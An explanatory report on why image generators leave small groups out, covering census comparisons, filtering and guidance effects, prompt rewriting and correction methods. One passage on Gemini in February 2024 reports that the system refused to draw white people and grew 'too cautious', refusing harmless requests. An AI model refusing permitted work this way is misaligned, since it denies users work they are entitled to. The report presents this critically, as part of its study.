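| Urban Indians, one in ten recognisable | 3.3% | 18% | 3.4% |
| All Indigenous peoples of Bangladesh | 1% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| Chakma | 0.3% | 86% | 74% |

The man's pictures are good evidence that the model drew too few people like him. Chance could not explain his result if every urban Indian looked urban, but the prompts asked for a front-facing photo, so he had to judge where people lived by their clothes and backgrounds. Many people from Delhi would look no different in such a picture from people in a village. Finding no recognisably urban people in a hundred images rules out rates above 3%, so the result shows under-representation only if at least one urban Indian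 in eleven would be recognisable as urban in a portrait, which is a modest requirement.

The woman's pictures are much weaker evidence. A model that drew Indigenous Bangladeshis at exactly their census share would show none in a hundred images more than a third of the time. Only fifty of the hundred images were relevant to a woman looking for someone like herself, because she had seen no women in the set for "a person from Bangladesh". In fifty images, the same model would probably show no Indigenous people. But Indigenous organisations consider the census figure far too low. If the true share were 3%, the chance of seeing none in a hundred images would be just under 5%, so any judgment of the model depends partly on a disputed population count.

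None of this refutes her complaint. A proportionate model could have produced her hundred pictures, but a model that never draws her people would be 2.7 times as likely to produce them. She also wasn't making a claim about rates, since she knew her people are few.

A proportionate model would often disappoint her in the same way. At a rate of 1%, a user needs 69 pictures for an even chance of seeing at least one Indigenous person, and at 0.3% she needs 231. A user from the Bengali majority will almost always find a Bengali in the first picture. Matching the census gives every citizen the same chance of being depicted, but users from small groups are still less likely to find someone like themselves.

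### What users of later systems report

Stable Diffusion 2.1 was released in 2022. Later studies have also found unhappy users, though many of the users' complaints are about people being drawn badly rather than being left out.

Some participants in *Back to the Communities* reported that models could not represent their culture at all, even on request, and that this upset them. One was "very much concerned" that the generated faces looked so unlike Rohingya people. In *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, a study of disabled people who use generative AI, a woman called Ann asked ChatGPT for a Christmas graphic of Black women with ornaments. It produced only "the same type of black women", which "didn't sit right" with her.

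*Rethinking digital and AI inclusion* describes a woman called Leza, who was making an illustrated e-book about herself with a team of researchers. The generated pictures of her looked like a Barbie doll. She and the team refined the prompt until it specified a chubby young woman with short blond hair, large earrings and a red T-shirt, but the pictures still didn't match how she saw herself. In the end she put her own photograph on the cover and used generated pictures inside.

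These are single cases, so they can't show how common the problem is. But Leza's case involves a burden that is easier to establish than hurt feelings and would harm even someone who wasn't upset. She and the team had to do extra work, and the tool still failed. In their study of exoticism, Ghosh and colleagues advise users from marginalised groups to keep rewriting their prompts, and admit that this burdens them unfairly. A researcher could measure that burden by counting how many attempts people from different groups need and how often they give up.

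### What invisibility does to people

Psychologists were studying invisibility before image generators existed. Stephanie Fryberg and others have written about how rarely Americans see Native Americans shown living ordinary lives today. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) cites this research as evidence that erasure weakens Native American students' sense of self and of belonging in education. It also cites similar findings that queer biology students feel less at home in courses that present sex as strictly binary.

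Vassel and colleagues also call the research on Indigenous people scant, and the immediate and long-term effects of erasure underexplored. Erasure in this literature includes stereotypes, such as sports mascots, so it is hard to separate the effect of seeing nobody from the effect of seeing a caricature. The literature also concerns a whole environment of lessons, films and advertisements. One image generator is a small part of this, unless schools and publishers start to use its pictures in place of the old ones.

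Vassel and colleagues examined 150,000 very short stories that five language models wrote about students in American classrooms. Only 47 mentioned Native Americans, and more than three-quarters of those treated them as a subject from history. In one of these, a girl's essays show empathy for displaced Native Americans. At most 11 stories had a Native American as a present-day character. One features Ben from Chicago, who "defied stereotypes" by winning an economics competition.

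Native Americans are about 1% of American schoolchildren, so a proportionate set of stories would have had about 1,500 Native American characters, although a story's hero can be Native American without being identified as such. The shortfall is good evidence that Native Americans are nearly absent from these written stories. But no students read them, so the claim that the stories would hurt Native American students rests on the earlier research.

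### What other people come to believe

Absence could also harm a group by shaping what everyone else believes, if viewers learn from pictures who exists and who does which job. Gerbner believed that people learn this way from television. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) tested a version of this idea with generated faces in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. They preregistered four experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

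The participants were US residents whose first language was English. Each looked at six pictures, answered questions about every one, and then estimated a percentage. The researchers calculated that they needed 135 participants to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. The table compares their estimates with those of the participants who saw pictures.

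| What participants estimated | Non-inclusive set | Its effect | Inclusive set | Its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists who are White | Six White people | Not significant | One person from each of six racial groups | Lower estimate |
| Share of US accountants, mathematicians or tailors who are men | Six men | Higher estimate | Three men and three women | Lower estimate |
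| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Higher estimate | Men with varied facial hair | Lower estimate |
| Share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with covered heads | Higher estimate | Three with covered heads and three without | Lower estimate |

Telling participants that the pictures came from AI rather than from an artist made no significant difference. The paper shows that six pictures can move an estimate, but not precisely how far, because it presents its results as box plots with significance levels and states no effect sizes.

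The first experiment comes closest to a test of absence, because five of the six racial groups were missing from the non-inclusive set. It is also the only experiment in which the non-inclusive set had no significant effect. Perhaps participants already expected chefs and journalists to be mostly White, so the pictures gave them no new information.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, which assumes that people's original estimates were too high. In the inclusive set, one journalist in six was White. Most American journalists are White, so a viewer who took the pictures literally would have made a less accurate estimate. Participants gave all their estimates right after seeing the pictures, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts.

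None of these experiments tests the disappearance of one small group. Even if a model showed groups in proportion to their share of the population, a group with a 1% share would be missing from about 94% of sets of six images, so viewers could learn almost nothing from its absence. Researchers could test this properly by showing people a hundred portraits from Bangladesh, with either one Indigenous face or none, and then asking which peoples live there. One face in a hundred would probably have a much smaller effect than six faces out of six. Detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes about a hundred times as many participants, or more than 13,000 instead of 135.

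Evidence from older media has similar limits. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,800 participants, in which counter-stereotypical depictions in the media reduced bias compared with stereotypical ones. But the experiments varied how the media portray minorities, not whether a small population appears at all.

People might learn more from months of use than from six pictures. Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI system become more biased themselves. Their experiments involved 1,401 participants, and one used a text-to-image model. In the first experiment, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy on average, then saw the answer of an AI system biased towards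 "sad". They chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before they used the system and 61.4% of the time by the last block of trials, even though they judged each set before seeing the system's answer.

This makes it plausible that people learn gradually from a skewed source. But the participants received an explicit answer hundreds of times. Someone who never sees a Chakma face gets no such signal, and may go on knowing nothing about the Chakma.

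### When generated pictures become training data

A third possible route to harm is through future models. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) warns that if generated images with exaggerated stereotypes get into the training data of later models, those models could become even more biased. The paper doesn't test this possibility.

Suppose that a group appears in 1% of real photographs, and that every generator draws a group at 80% of its share in the training pictures. A generator that learns only from real photographs then draws the group 0.8% of the time. If half the training pictures of each later generator come from its predecessor, the rate gradually falls to about 0.67% and settles there. If nine-tenths do, it settles at about 0.29%. On these assumptions, training on generated pictures makes an existing shortage worse, but the group disappears completely only if developers stop using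 real photographs altogether.

Losses can happen much faster in other kinds of systems. Glickman and Sharot trained a classifier on human answers that were 53% "sad", and it answered "sad" 65% of the time. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight lean, it answered "sad" every time. A classifier that always gives the most likely answer will never give the less likely one if it has no other information. An image generator draws at random, so it can keep producing a rare group. This result is therefore a poor guide to what generators would do.

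### Equal standing

Engelmann and Susser argue that inaccuracy is the wrong thing to look for in generated pictures. They cite a study of image searches in which "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce but arguably still reinforced women's lower status. In their view, an inaccurate picture is unjust only if it helps give some people a lower standing than others.

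Their standard is the philosopher Nancy Fraser's *parity of participation*, which holds that society should let all its adult members "interact with one another as peers". To do this, people need enough money and other resources, and institutions that don't treat their kind of person as worth less. Fraser gives the example of a Black banker on Wall Street who has the resources but is denied equal standing when taxis won't stop. Institutions can deny people equal standing by exaggerating how different they are or by ignoring what makes them distinct. A generator that puts every Indigenous person in a headdress would be exaggerating their difference, and one that never shows them could be ignoring it.

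This argument is attractive for a very small people because it doesn't depend on the size of the group. A Chakma woman has the same claim to equal standing as a Bengali woman, so a developer can't answer her complaint just by showing that the pictures match the census. But an empty sample doesn't prove her case. She would have to show that the omission helps keep her people in a lower position. She could point out that Bangladesh's constitution speaks of "tribes" and "minor races", and that its governments have long refused to use the word "Indigenous". A generator that shows only Bengalis fits that pattern. It is harder to establish that the generator makes anything worse, and land disputes probably matter far more to whether the Chakma can live as the equals of other citizens.

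The argument also seems to imply that explicit prompts matter more than open ones, although Engelmann and Susser don't discuss this. The Chakma's fair share of the pictures for an open prompt will always be tiny, but a developer could ensure that a Chakma teacher who asks for a picture of a Chakma classroom gets one as good as a Bengali teacher would get, and could do the same for a people of any size.

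Engelmann and Susser leave such judgements to public debate, which is a weakness when the group concerned is small. Its members have few voices in the debate, and people who already regard them as lesser may not listen. The debate is fair only if the participants already have much of the equality it is supposed to secure. Engelmann and Susser also warn that powerful members of a group can impose their own picture of it on the rest, and a small community may have only a handful of people who deal with outsiders.

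### Reasons not to want to be seen

The angriest person in the 2024 interviews was the woman from Venezuela, whose pictures did include people like her. Her set contained the eight blocked images, and some of the others showed women with few or no clothes. She was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes. The Canadian man and the Bangladeshi woman, who found nobody like themselves, used the words "sad" and "disappointing". Fourteen interviews are too few to rank the two harms, but they suggest that being portrayed badly can be worse than not being shown at all.

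Other groups have reason to agree. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reviews studies in which models mostly drew disabled people as wheelchair users, and often as old, sad or lonely. Vassel and colleagues report that stereotyped text and images harm Indigenous people's well-being by making them feel like outsiders. If a developer makes a group appear more often without improving how the model draws it, more viewers will see the stereotypes.

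Visibility can also carry a risk before anyone generates a picture. To depict a small ethnic group reliably, a developer may need many photographs of its members, labelled with their identity. The same photographs could train software to pick those people out in a crowd, and Chinese companies have already built face recognition that flags Uyghurs. For a persecuted minority, that danger outweighs the small benefit of appearing in a stranger's picture. A community could reduce the danger by keeping control of the photographs, but few small communities have the power to bargain with a large technology company.

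Some communities may prefer to be left out. One participant in *Back to the Communities* suggested that when a small community chooses to keep its information out of AI training, models should refuse certain requests and explain that "we are not allowed to generate anything about this community". If a community has made that choice, a count of zero means that the system is working, and an auditor would be wrong to report it as erasure. But the participant who was concerned about the Rohingya faces was in the same study, so a developer can't assume that a small community wants to be left out.

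An open refusal also differs from a silent substitution. *Back to the Communities* recommends that a model with too little information about canjeero, a Somali flatbread, should tell the user so instead of drawing chapati or Ethiopian injera. This works when the prompt names the thing. But a model asked for "a person from Bangladesh" can always draw a Bengali, so it has no reason to refuse, and the user never learns that anyone was left out.

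Another objection is that a user's pictures are not a public record. If a census or a national museum leaves a people out, everyone who consults it finds the same gap, and Gerbner's viewers all watched the same cast. But nobody relies on generated portraits to find out who lives in Bangladesh, and another user would have got different ones. On this view, the woman's disappointment was real but had no wider significance, and she might have ended it by naming her people in the prompt.

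The objection holds for one user's pictures, but less well for the model that produced them. Suppose a million people each make ten pictures with a model that draws some group 1% of the time. About 90% of these users will see nobody from the group, but all the users together will make about 100,000 pictures of its members, and some of those will end up in lessons and advertisements. If the model never draws the group, users who don't name it will have no such pictures to publish. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images circulate online. How often a small population appears among them depends on how often the models draw it, what users ask for and which pictures they publish. Interviews about a hundred private pictures can't measure any of these.

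## Why do models leave groups out, and what happens when developers correct it?

Developers collect pictures and captions from the web, discard most of them, train a model on the rest, speed it up, adjust it to people's preferences and often put a language model in front of it. A group's share can shrink at each stage, and small losses compound. If a group kept four-fifths of its share at each of six stages, it would fall from 4% to about 1%.

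The strength of the evidence for these losses varies by stage. At some stages, researchers have changed one factor and seen the images change, but at others they have found only correlations.

### The training pictures

Much of what outsiders know about training data concerns the datasets of LAION, a nonprofit whose lists of web images and captions went into early versions of Stable Diffusion. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to draw more than 276 million boxes around people in one of these datasets and label their perceived gender and race. How often men and women appear alongside a concept in the data predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and the vision model CLIP. Schwöbel and colleagues similarly found that a language model mostly copied the imbalance in its text. Both findings are correlations, since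 neither team retrained a model on different data to test whether the bias would change.

The data can't be the whole explanation. AlDahoul and colleagues compared 88,714 LAION images with 10,000 pictures of "a person" from SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. White people made up 63% of the LAION sample but 47% of SDXL's pictures, while men made up half of the sample but 65% of the pictures. Something between the data and the pictures had reduced the racial imbalance and introduced a gender imbalance.

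*Transformers Learn the Optimal DDPM Denoiser for Multi-Token GMMs* (2026) describes a small experiment that did change the data. A model learned to draw four handwritten digits, with only 30% of the available examples of the digit 2. The quality of its 2s improved more slowly than that of the other digits, so scarcity can make a model worse at drawing something, at least for a while. However, the experiment didn't measure how often the model drew a 2 unprompted, and results for digits may not apply to human faces.

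### The pictures that developers throw away

Web captions are often useless, so developers commonly use CLIP to score how well each caption matches its picture and keep only the best matches. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated this step on 12.8 million image-caption pairs and kept the top 30%. Among pictures in which software found a single face, men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards, so women's share fell modestly, from 41% to 38%. Captions mentioning gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions mentioning other groups, and captions in languages that were already rare tended to pass less often than those in common ones.

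The filter doesn't always favour the majority, since Black faces passed more often than White faces, and Asian faces passed least often. Hong and colleagues caution that group membership may not explain a low pass rate, because pictures of some groups may come from websites with better captions. They show that filtering changed the dataset, but they didn't train an image generator on either the filtered or the unfiltered version.

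While developing DALL-E 2, OpenAI compared a model trained on unfiltered data with one trained after violent and sexual pictures had been removed. Asked for "a ceo", the first drew mostly men and the second drew almost only men. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company also counted words in the captions to see what else the filtering had removed. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. OpenAI then gave the remaining pictures of women more weight in training, which reduced the changes in word frequency to about 1%. For DALL-E 3 it loosened the filters, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* says this reduced the model's bias against generating women. This is causal evidence, but it comes from the company itself and concerns women, who are a much larger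 group than many of those that models leave out.

Developers also filter pictures by how attractive they look, using tools such as the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores each picture for beauty. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined a strict cut-off that keeps about 625,000 of 1.2 billion pictures. Pictures with captions mentioning women were more likely than average to be kept, and those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The word "transgender" appeared nine times in the remaining captions, and "non-binary" didn't appear at all. When the team scored works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, none of the 6,191 objects from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas reached even a looser cut-off. Many of those objects are sculptures, and the predictor tends to score flat pictures higher, so culture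 isn't the only possible reason.

This kind of filtering is still used. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a dataset that was reduced from 39.1 million pictures to 26.5 million by filtering on an aesthetic score. But nobody has shown how much such filtering changes who appears in generated pictures, and outsiders can't easily find out for current models. Taylor and colleagues note that the developer of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large describes its training data only as varied and partly synthetic.

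### What captions leave unsaid

People who write captions in English often mention race only when the person isn't white. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of doctors, 90 of them white and ten Black. If five of the Black doctors are captioned "a Black doctor" and everyone else is captioned "a doctor", only five of the 95 photographs captioned "a doctor" show a Black person. Given the prompt "a doctor", a model that learned only from exact caption matches would draw a Black doctor 5.3% of the time instead of 10%. It would still reliably draw a Black doctor when the prompt asked for one, the pattern Wei and colleagues found in all eight of their models.

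Real models also learn something about "doctor" from the longer caption, so the true effect should be smaller. The evidence for this effect is indirect. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier work in which Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training data. Much, but not all, of the exaggeration disappeared once the researchers allowed for the difference between detailed training captions and short, neutral prompts.

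### Guidance: a worked example

Most diffusion models use *guidance* to make pictures fit their prompts better. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another with a blank prompt. The guidance scale, w, sets how far the result moves from the blank-prompt prediction toward the prompted one. At w = 1, the result equals the prompted prediction, and at higher values it goes past it. Common defaults are between 4 and 7.5.

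Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give the distribution that guidance aims for:

guided probability of an image ∝ p(image) × p(prompt given image)^w

Assume, for simplicity, that all pictures of a group fit the prompt equally well. The formula then gives the group's odds, meaning its share divided by everyone else's share:

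odds at scale w = blank-prompt odds × (odds at w = 1 / blank-prompt odds)^w

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the faces for a blank prompt and 5% of those for "a doctor" at w = 1. The group's odds are 0.111 for the blank prompt and 0.0526 for "a doctor", which is 0.474 times as high. At w = 7, its odds for "a doctor" are 0.111 × 0.474^7, or about 0.0006. Its share of doctors falls from 5% to 0.06%, and a sample of a thousand doctors would include no one from the group more than half the time.

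| Group's share with a blank prompt | At w = 1 | At w = 3 | At w = 5 | At w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.26% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 5% | 26% | 70% | 94% |

So whether or not a group is rare, guidance reduces its share of the images if the model associates it less with the prompt than with pictures in general, and increases its share if the model associates it more with the prompt.

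This simplified model exaggerates the effect of the scale, because pictures within a group vary in how well they fit a prompt and real samplers don't hit the target distribution exactly. When Kim and colleagues ran FLUX.2 at five scales from 1 to 5, the share of women in an occupation still moved by 15.9 percentage points on average, a large effect for one setting. They changed only the scale, so the effect is causal.

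FLUX.2 leans towards women when the prompt is blank, and guidance pushed pictures of an occupation towards men unless about 63% of them already showed women. When the researchers shifted the blank prompt towards "male", that threshold fell to 50%.

Roos and colleagues found the same dependence on guidance in small models trained on deliberately skewed data. The models' output was less skewed than their data under weak guidance and more skewed under strong guidance. They also varied the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1 for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". More steps raised the share of men from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of everyone else fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. The quality score stopped improving early, but the share of men kept rising with further steps.

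### Faster models and popular pictures

Developers often use distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a slower "teacher" in a few steps. *BiasIG* found that three distilled versions of SDXL scored markedly worse on bias than SDXL itself. An earlier benchmark, *BIGbench* (2024), suggests that a student relies on simpler rules and loses features that were marginal in the teacher. This explanation is plausible but untested for groups of people.

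The best experiment on distillation concerns variety in general. Distilled models tend to produce similar pictures from different noise. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026), researchers gave the teacher control of the first step and left the student's last three steps unchanged. This restored most of the variety, showing that the loss occurs in the first step. It remains unknown whether the recovered variety includes missing groups.

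Many developers then tune a model to produce pictures that people prefer. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found that raters in two datasets of human image preferences favoured some genders and ethnicities over others across 42 activities. The paper treats this as a risk for video models tuned on such preferences. Imbalanced preference data is only indirect evidence of which faces a tuned image generator draws.

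### What the rewritten prompt adds

The last stage is prompt rewriting, which happens before the image is generated. In September 2026, Urman and colleagues published WORLDVIEW, an audit of the language models that rewrite prompts in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. They wrote 280 English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room". They then adapted each prompt to 31 pairings of language and place, covering 15 languages, by adding the place and translating the prompt into a local language where necessary. Including the originals, this made 8,960 prompts.

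The first measure was how much naming a place changed the rewritten text, compared with the rewrite of the same prompt with no place. Naming the United States changed it least in all three systems. Naming Finland, with prompts in Finnish, changed it most. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland may well differ from one in Texas. The second measure is more informative because it detects a narrow set of words that recurs whatever the subject. For Swiss and Nordic places, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77–96% of the rewrites. Rewrites for Finland included snow and birches even when the prompt was about politics or advertising. Those for Egypt included pyramids, and those for Mexico included sombreros.

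To test whether the image model would have drawn these details without the rewriting, the team gave prompts about the US, the UK, Australia and India, and GPT Image's rewrites of them, to two image models that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. All other settings stayed the same. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only after rewriting, as did pubs and cobblestones of the British ones. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

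This design isolates the rewriter as a cause of stereotyping, but it has been applied to only one rewriter in four English-speaking settings, plus a smaller study of Switzerland. It also measures scenery and objects more than people. Nobody has yet used it to count missing groups, although Urman and colleagues point out that it would work for any social attribute. Alsudais, by contrast, found only a correlation. DALL-E 3's rewriter had added the word "traditional" in 50.3% of the cases where the picture showed traditional dress and in 16.6% of the rest.

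### Ways of changing who appears

The easiest correction also works through the prompt. When a request names no group, software adds one. According to *Balancing Act* (2024), Fair Diffusion looks up the prompt's subject in a table of concepts known to be biased and adds terms for the attribute being balanced. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a correction for prompts that don't specify race or gender in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. New Scientist reported that month that DALL·E 2 was adding words such as "black" or "female" to some requests.

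The approach can work well. *BiasIG* found that one such method improved an older Stable Diffusion model by 7.8% on its score for open prompts, more than a fine-tuning method did, but warns that fixing one kind of bias may worsen another. Results also depend on wording, and *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2025) found several prompting strategies largely ineffective against gender bias. Added terms also can't fix a model's inability to draw a group. If software names a group in 4% of prompts and the model succeeds in drawing it half the time, the group appears in about 2% of the pictures.

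Fine-tuning changes the model itself. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning work at the company Runway. Researchers combined lists of ethnicities, genders, ages and professions into prompts, generated pictures from them, and trained Stable Diffusion further on the results. Their fairness measure improved by 150% for skin tone and 97.7% for gender. The measure compares how often a group appears with how often light-skinned people or men appear, so a 150% improvement could take the ratio from 0.4 to 1 or from 0.02 to 0.05. The method also risks spreading stereotypes, because the new training pictures come from explicit prompts. If a model puts every member of some group in a headdress when asked to show that group, fine-tuning may teach it to do so by default.

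A third approach lets users set each group's share of the pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL separately for each of twelve combinations of race and gender, and their software picks among these versions at random, in proportions the user sets. When the target was equal shares, the six races appeared in nearly equal numbers across 10,000 pictures of "a person". The correction also carried over to words absent from the fine-tuning, such as "intelligent" and "poor". But a group outside the six race categories does not benefit until someone fine-tunes another version for it. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that shows users the gender, race and age shares of their pictures, so they can see the model's defaults and edit them.

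The fourth looks for unusual pictures without naming any group. In *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, Um and Ye (2024) add an invented word to the prompt and adjust its meaning while the picture forms. At intervals, their software predicts the finished picture, adds noise to the prediction and has the model remove the noise. A typical picture comes out almost unchanged, while an unusual one becomes more ordinary. The software therefore adjusts the invented word to make this change larger.

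"Minority" in this line of research means statistically rare. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025), which has the same goal, uses four "minority attributes" for faces: baldness, glasses, a moustache and a hat. Um and Ye show examples where their method turns "man" into someone older or non-white, so it sometimes helps. But a picture of a white man in a strange hat may be much rarer than one of a Black woman at a desk, so a sampler that favors rare images won't necessarily produce more images of Black women.

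### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known correction, in Google's Gemini chatbot, went wrong publicly. Gemini began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024, and within three weeks users were posting historically implausible results. The New York Times reported that a request for German soldiers in 1943 had produced people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. The Verge asked for a US senator from the 1800s and got what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although the first woman in the Senate took her seat in 1922. Other users complained that Gemini refused to draw white people at all.

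Google stopped generating pictures of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained on the company's blog that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the failures of earlier image generators. He wrote that someone who asks for football players may want a range of people. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. In the post, he didn't specify whether Google had tuned the image model or the rewriting of prompts. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a memo to staff. Google restored pictures of people for some paying users at the end of August, with a new image model.

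Adding people can also misrepresent a group's history, as the images of senators show. A picture of Black and Native American women in the nineteenth-century Senate hides the fact that the country kept them out. An auditor using the six-part definition of erasure could name that exclusion as the target.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem using 756 fact-checked cases about who took part in historical events. Instructions to diversify the people made DALL-E 3's pictures more varied but less accurate. The researchers then had a language model recall or look up who had been present and add this to the prompt, which restored much of the accuracy while keeping pictures varied elsewhere. The conflict is therefore partly an engineering failure, because a system can learn to distinguish requests about a particular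 historical setting, such as 1943, from requests that don't specify who the people are.

### The dispute over adjusting the default

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which federal agencies may buy only language models that put historical accuracy first and stay neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. According to the order, the pursuit of diversity, equity and inclusion "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes." One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. Its reasoning is that people who rely on a tool for facts are entitled to accurate answers, and that the government shouldn't buy tools that give up accuracy for an ideology.

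Defenders of adjustment reply that an unadjusted model isn't neutral either. The person it shows by default depends on which captions mention race, which pictures a filter kept and how high somebody set the guidance strength. None of these was meant to describe the world accurately, so leaving the result alone is also a decision about who appears. They add that a request for "a doctor" involves no historical fact that the model could get wrong, and that showing several kinds of doctor serves more of the people who ask.

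Both sides agree that the pictures of soldiers from 1943 were wrong, as Google itself said. They disagree about open prompts, for which accuracy is hard to judge until someone picks a population to compare the images with. The order defines a language model as one that responds in natural language, so it seems not to cover an image model alone, but it may cover the prompt rewriter. Silently adding "Black" to a prompt seems hard to reconcile with the order's neutrality rule. Letting users set the share of each group seems much easier to defend, and it also addresses the complaint that companies make these decisions in secret.

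A correction can go too far, or its effect can fade. Almost two years after the scandal, the newer Gemini image model that Balestri audited under-represented Black people. This result doesn't show that Google abandoned its earlier tuning in response to the criticism.

### Checking whether a correction worked

A developer who claims to have corrected a default should choose the prompts, the group and the number of pictures before generating any. Small groups require many pictures. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% of pictures, a test needs about 2,300 from each version of the model. The developer should report the counts before and after the correction, not just a percentage improvement. AlDahoul and colleagues come close to this standard. They used 10,000 pictures from each model, with the same prompt and classifier.

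Using the same labels before and after fine-tuning doesn't remove every labelling problem. A model fine-tuned on pictures of "an Indian man" may draw Indian men that the classifier recognises more easily. The count would then rise even if the model drew no more Indian men than before. To check for this, members of the group should look at a mixed sample of images from both versions without knowing which version made each one.

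Developers can check for caricature at the same time. Alsudais recorded by hand whether people wore traditional dress and whether their clothes suited the activity, and a developer could compare both rates before and after a correction. Developers also need to check that people within a group look different from one another. SDXL drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards and traditional clothes, so drawing more of them without varying their appearance would spread the stereotype. AlDahoul and colleagues built a second version of the model to vary the faces within each race.

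A corrected model also needs testing at different settings. Kim and colleagues took a Stable Diffusion model that other researchers had already corrected for gender and changed only the guidance scale. The share of women still moved by 19.3 percentage points on average. Their adjustment to the blank prompt cut this to 9.4 points. Tests should also include prompts like the soldiers of 1943, for which a wider range of people is a mistake, because Google's tuned model might have passed any test that only counted who appeared in images of football players.
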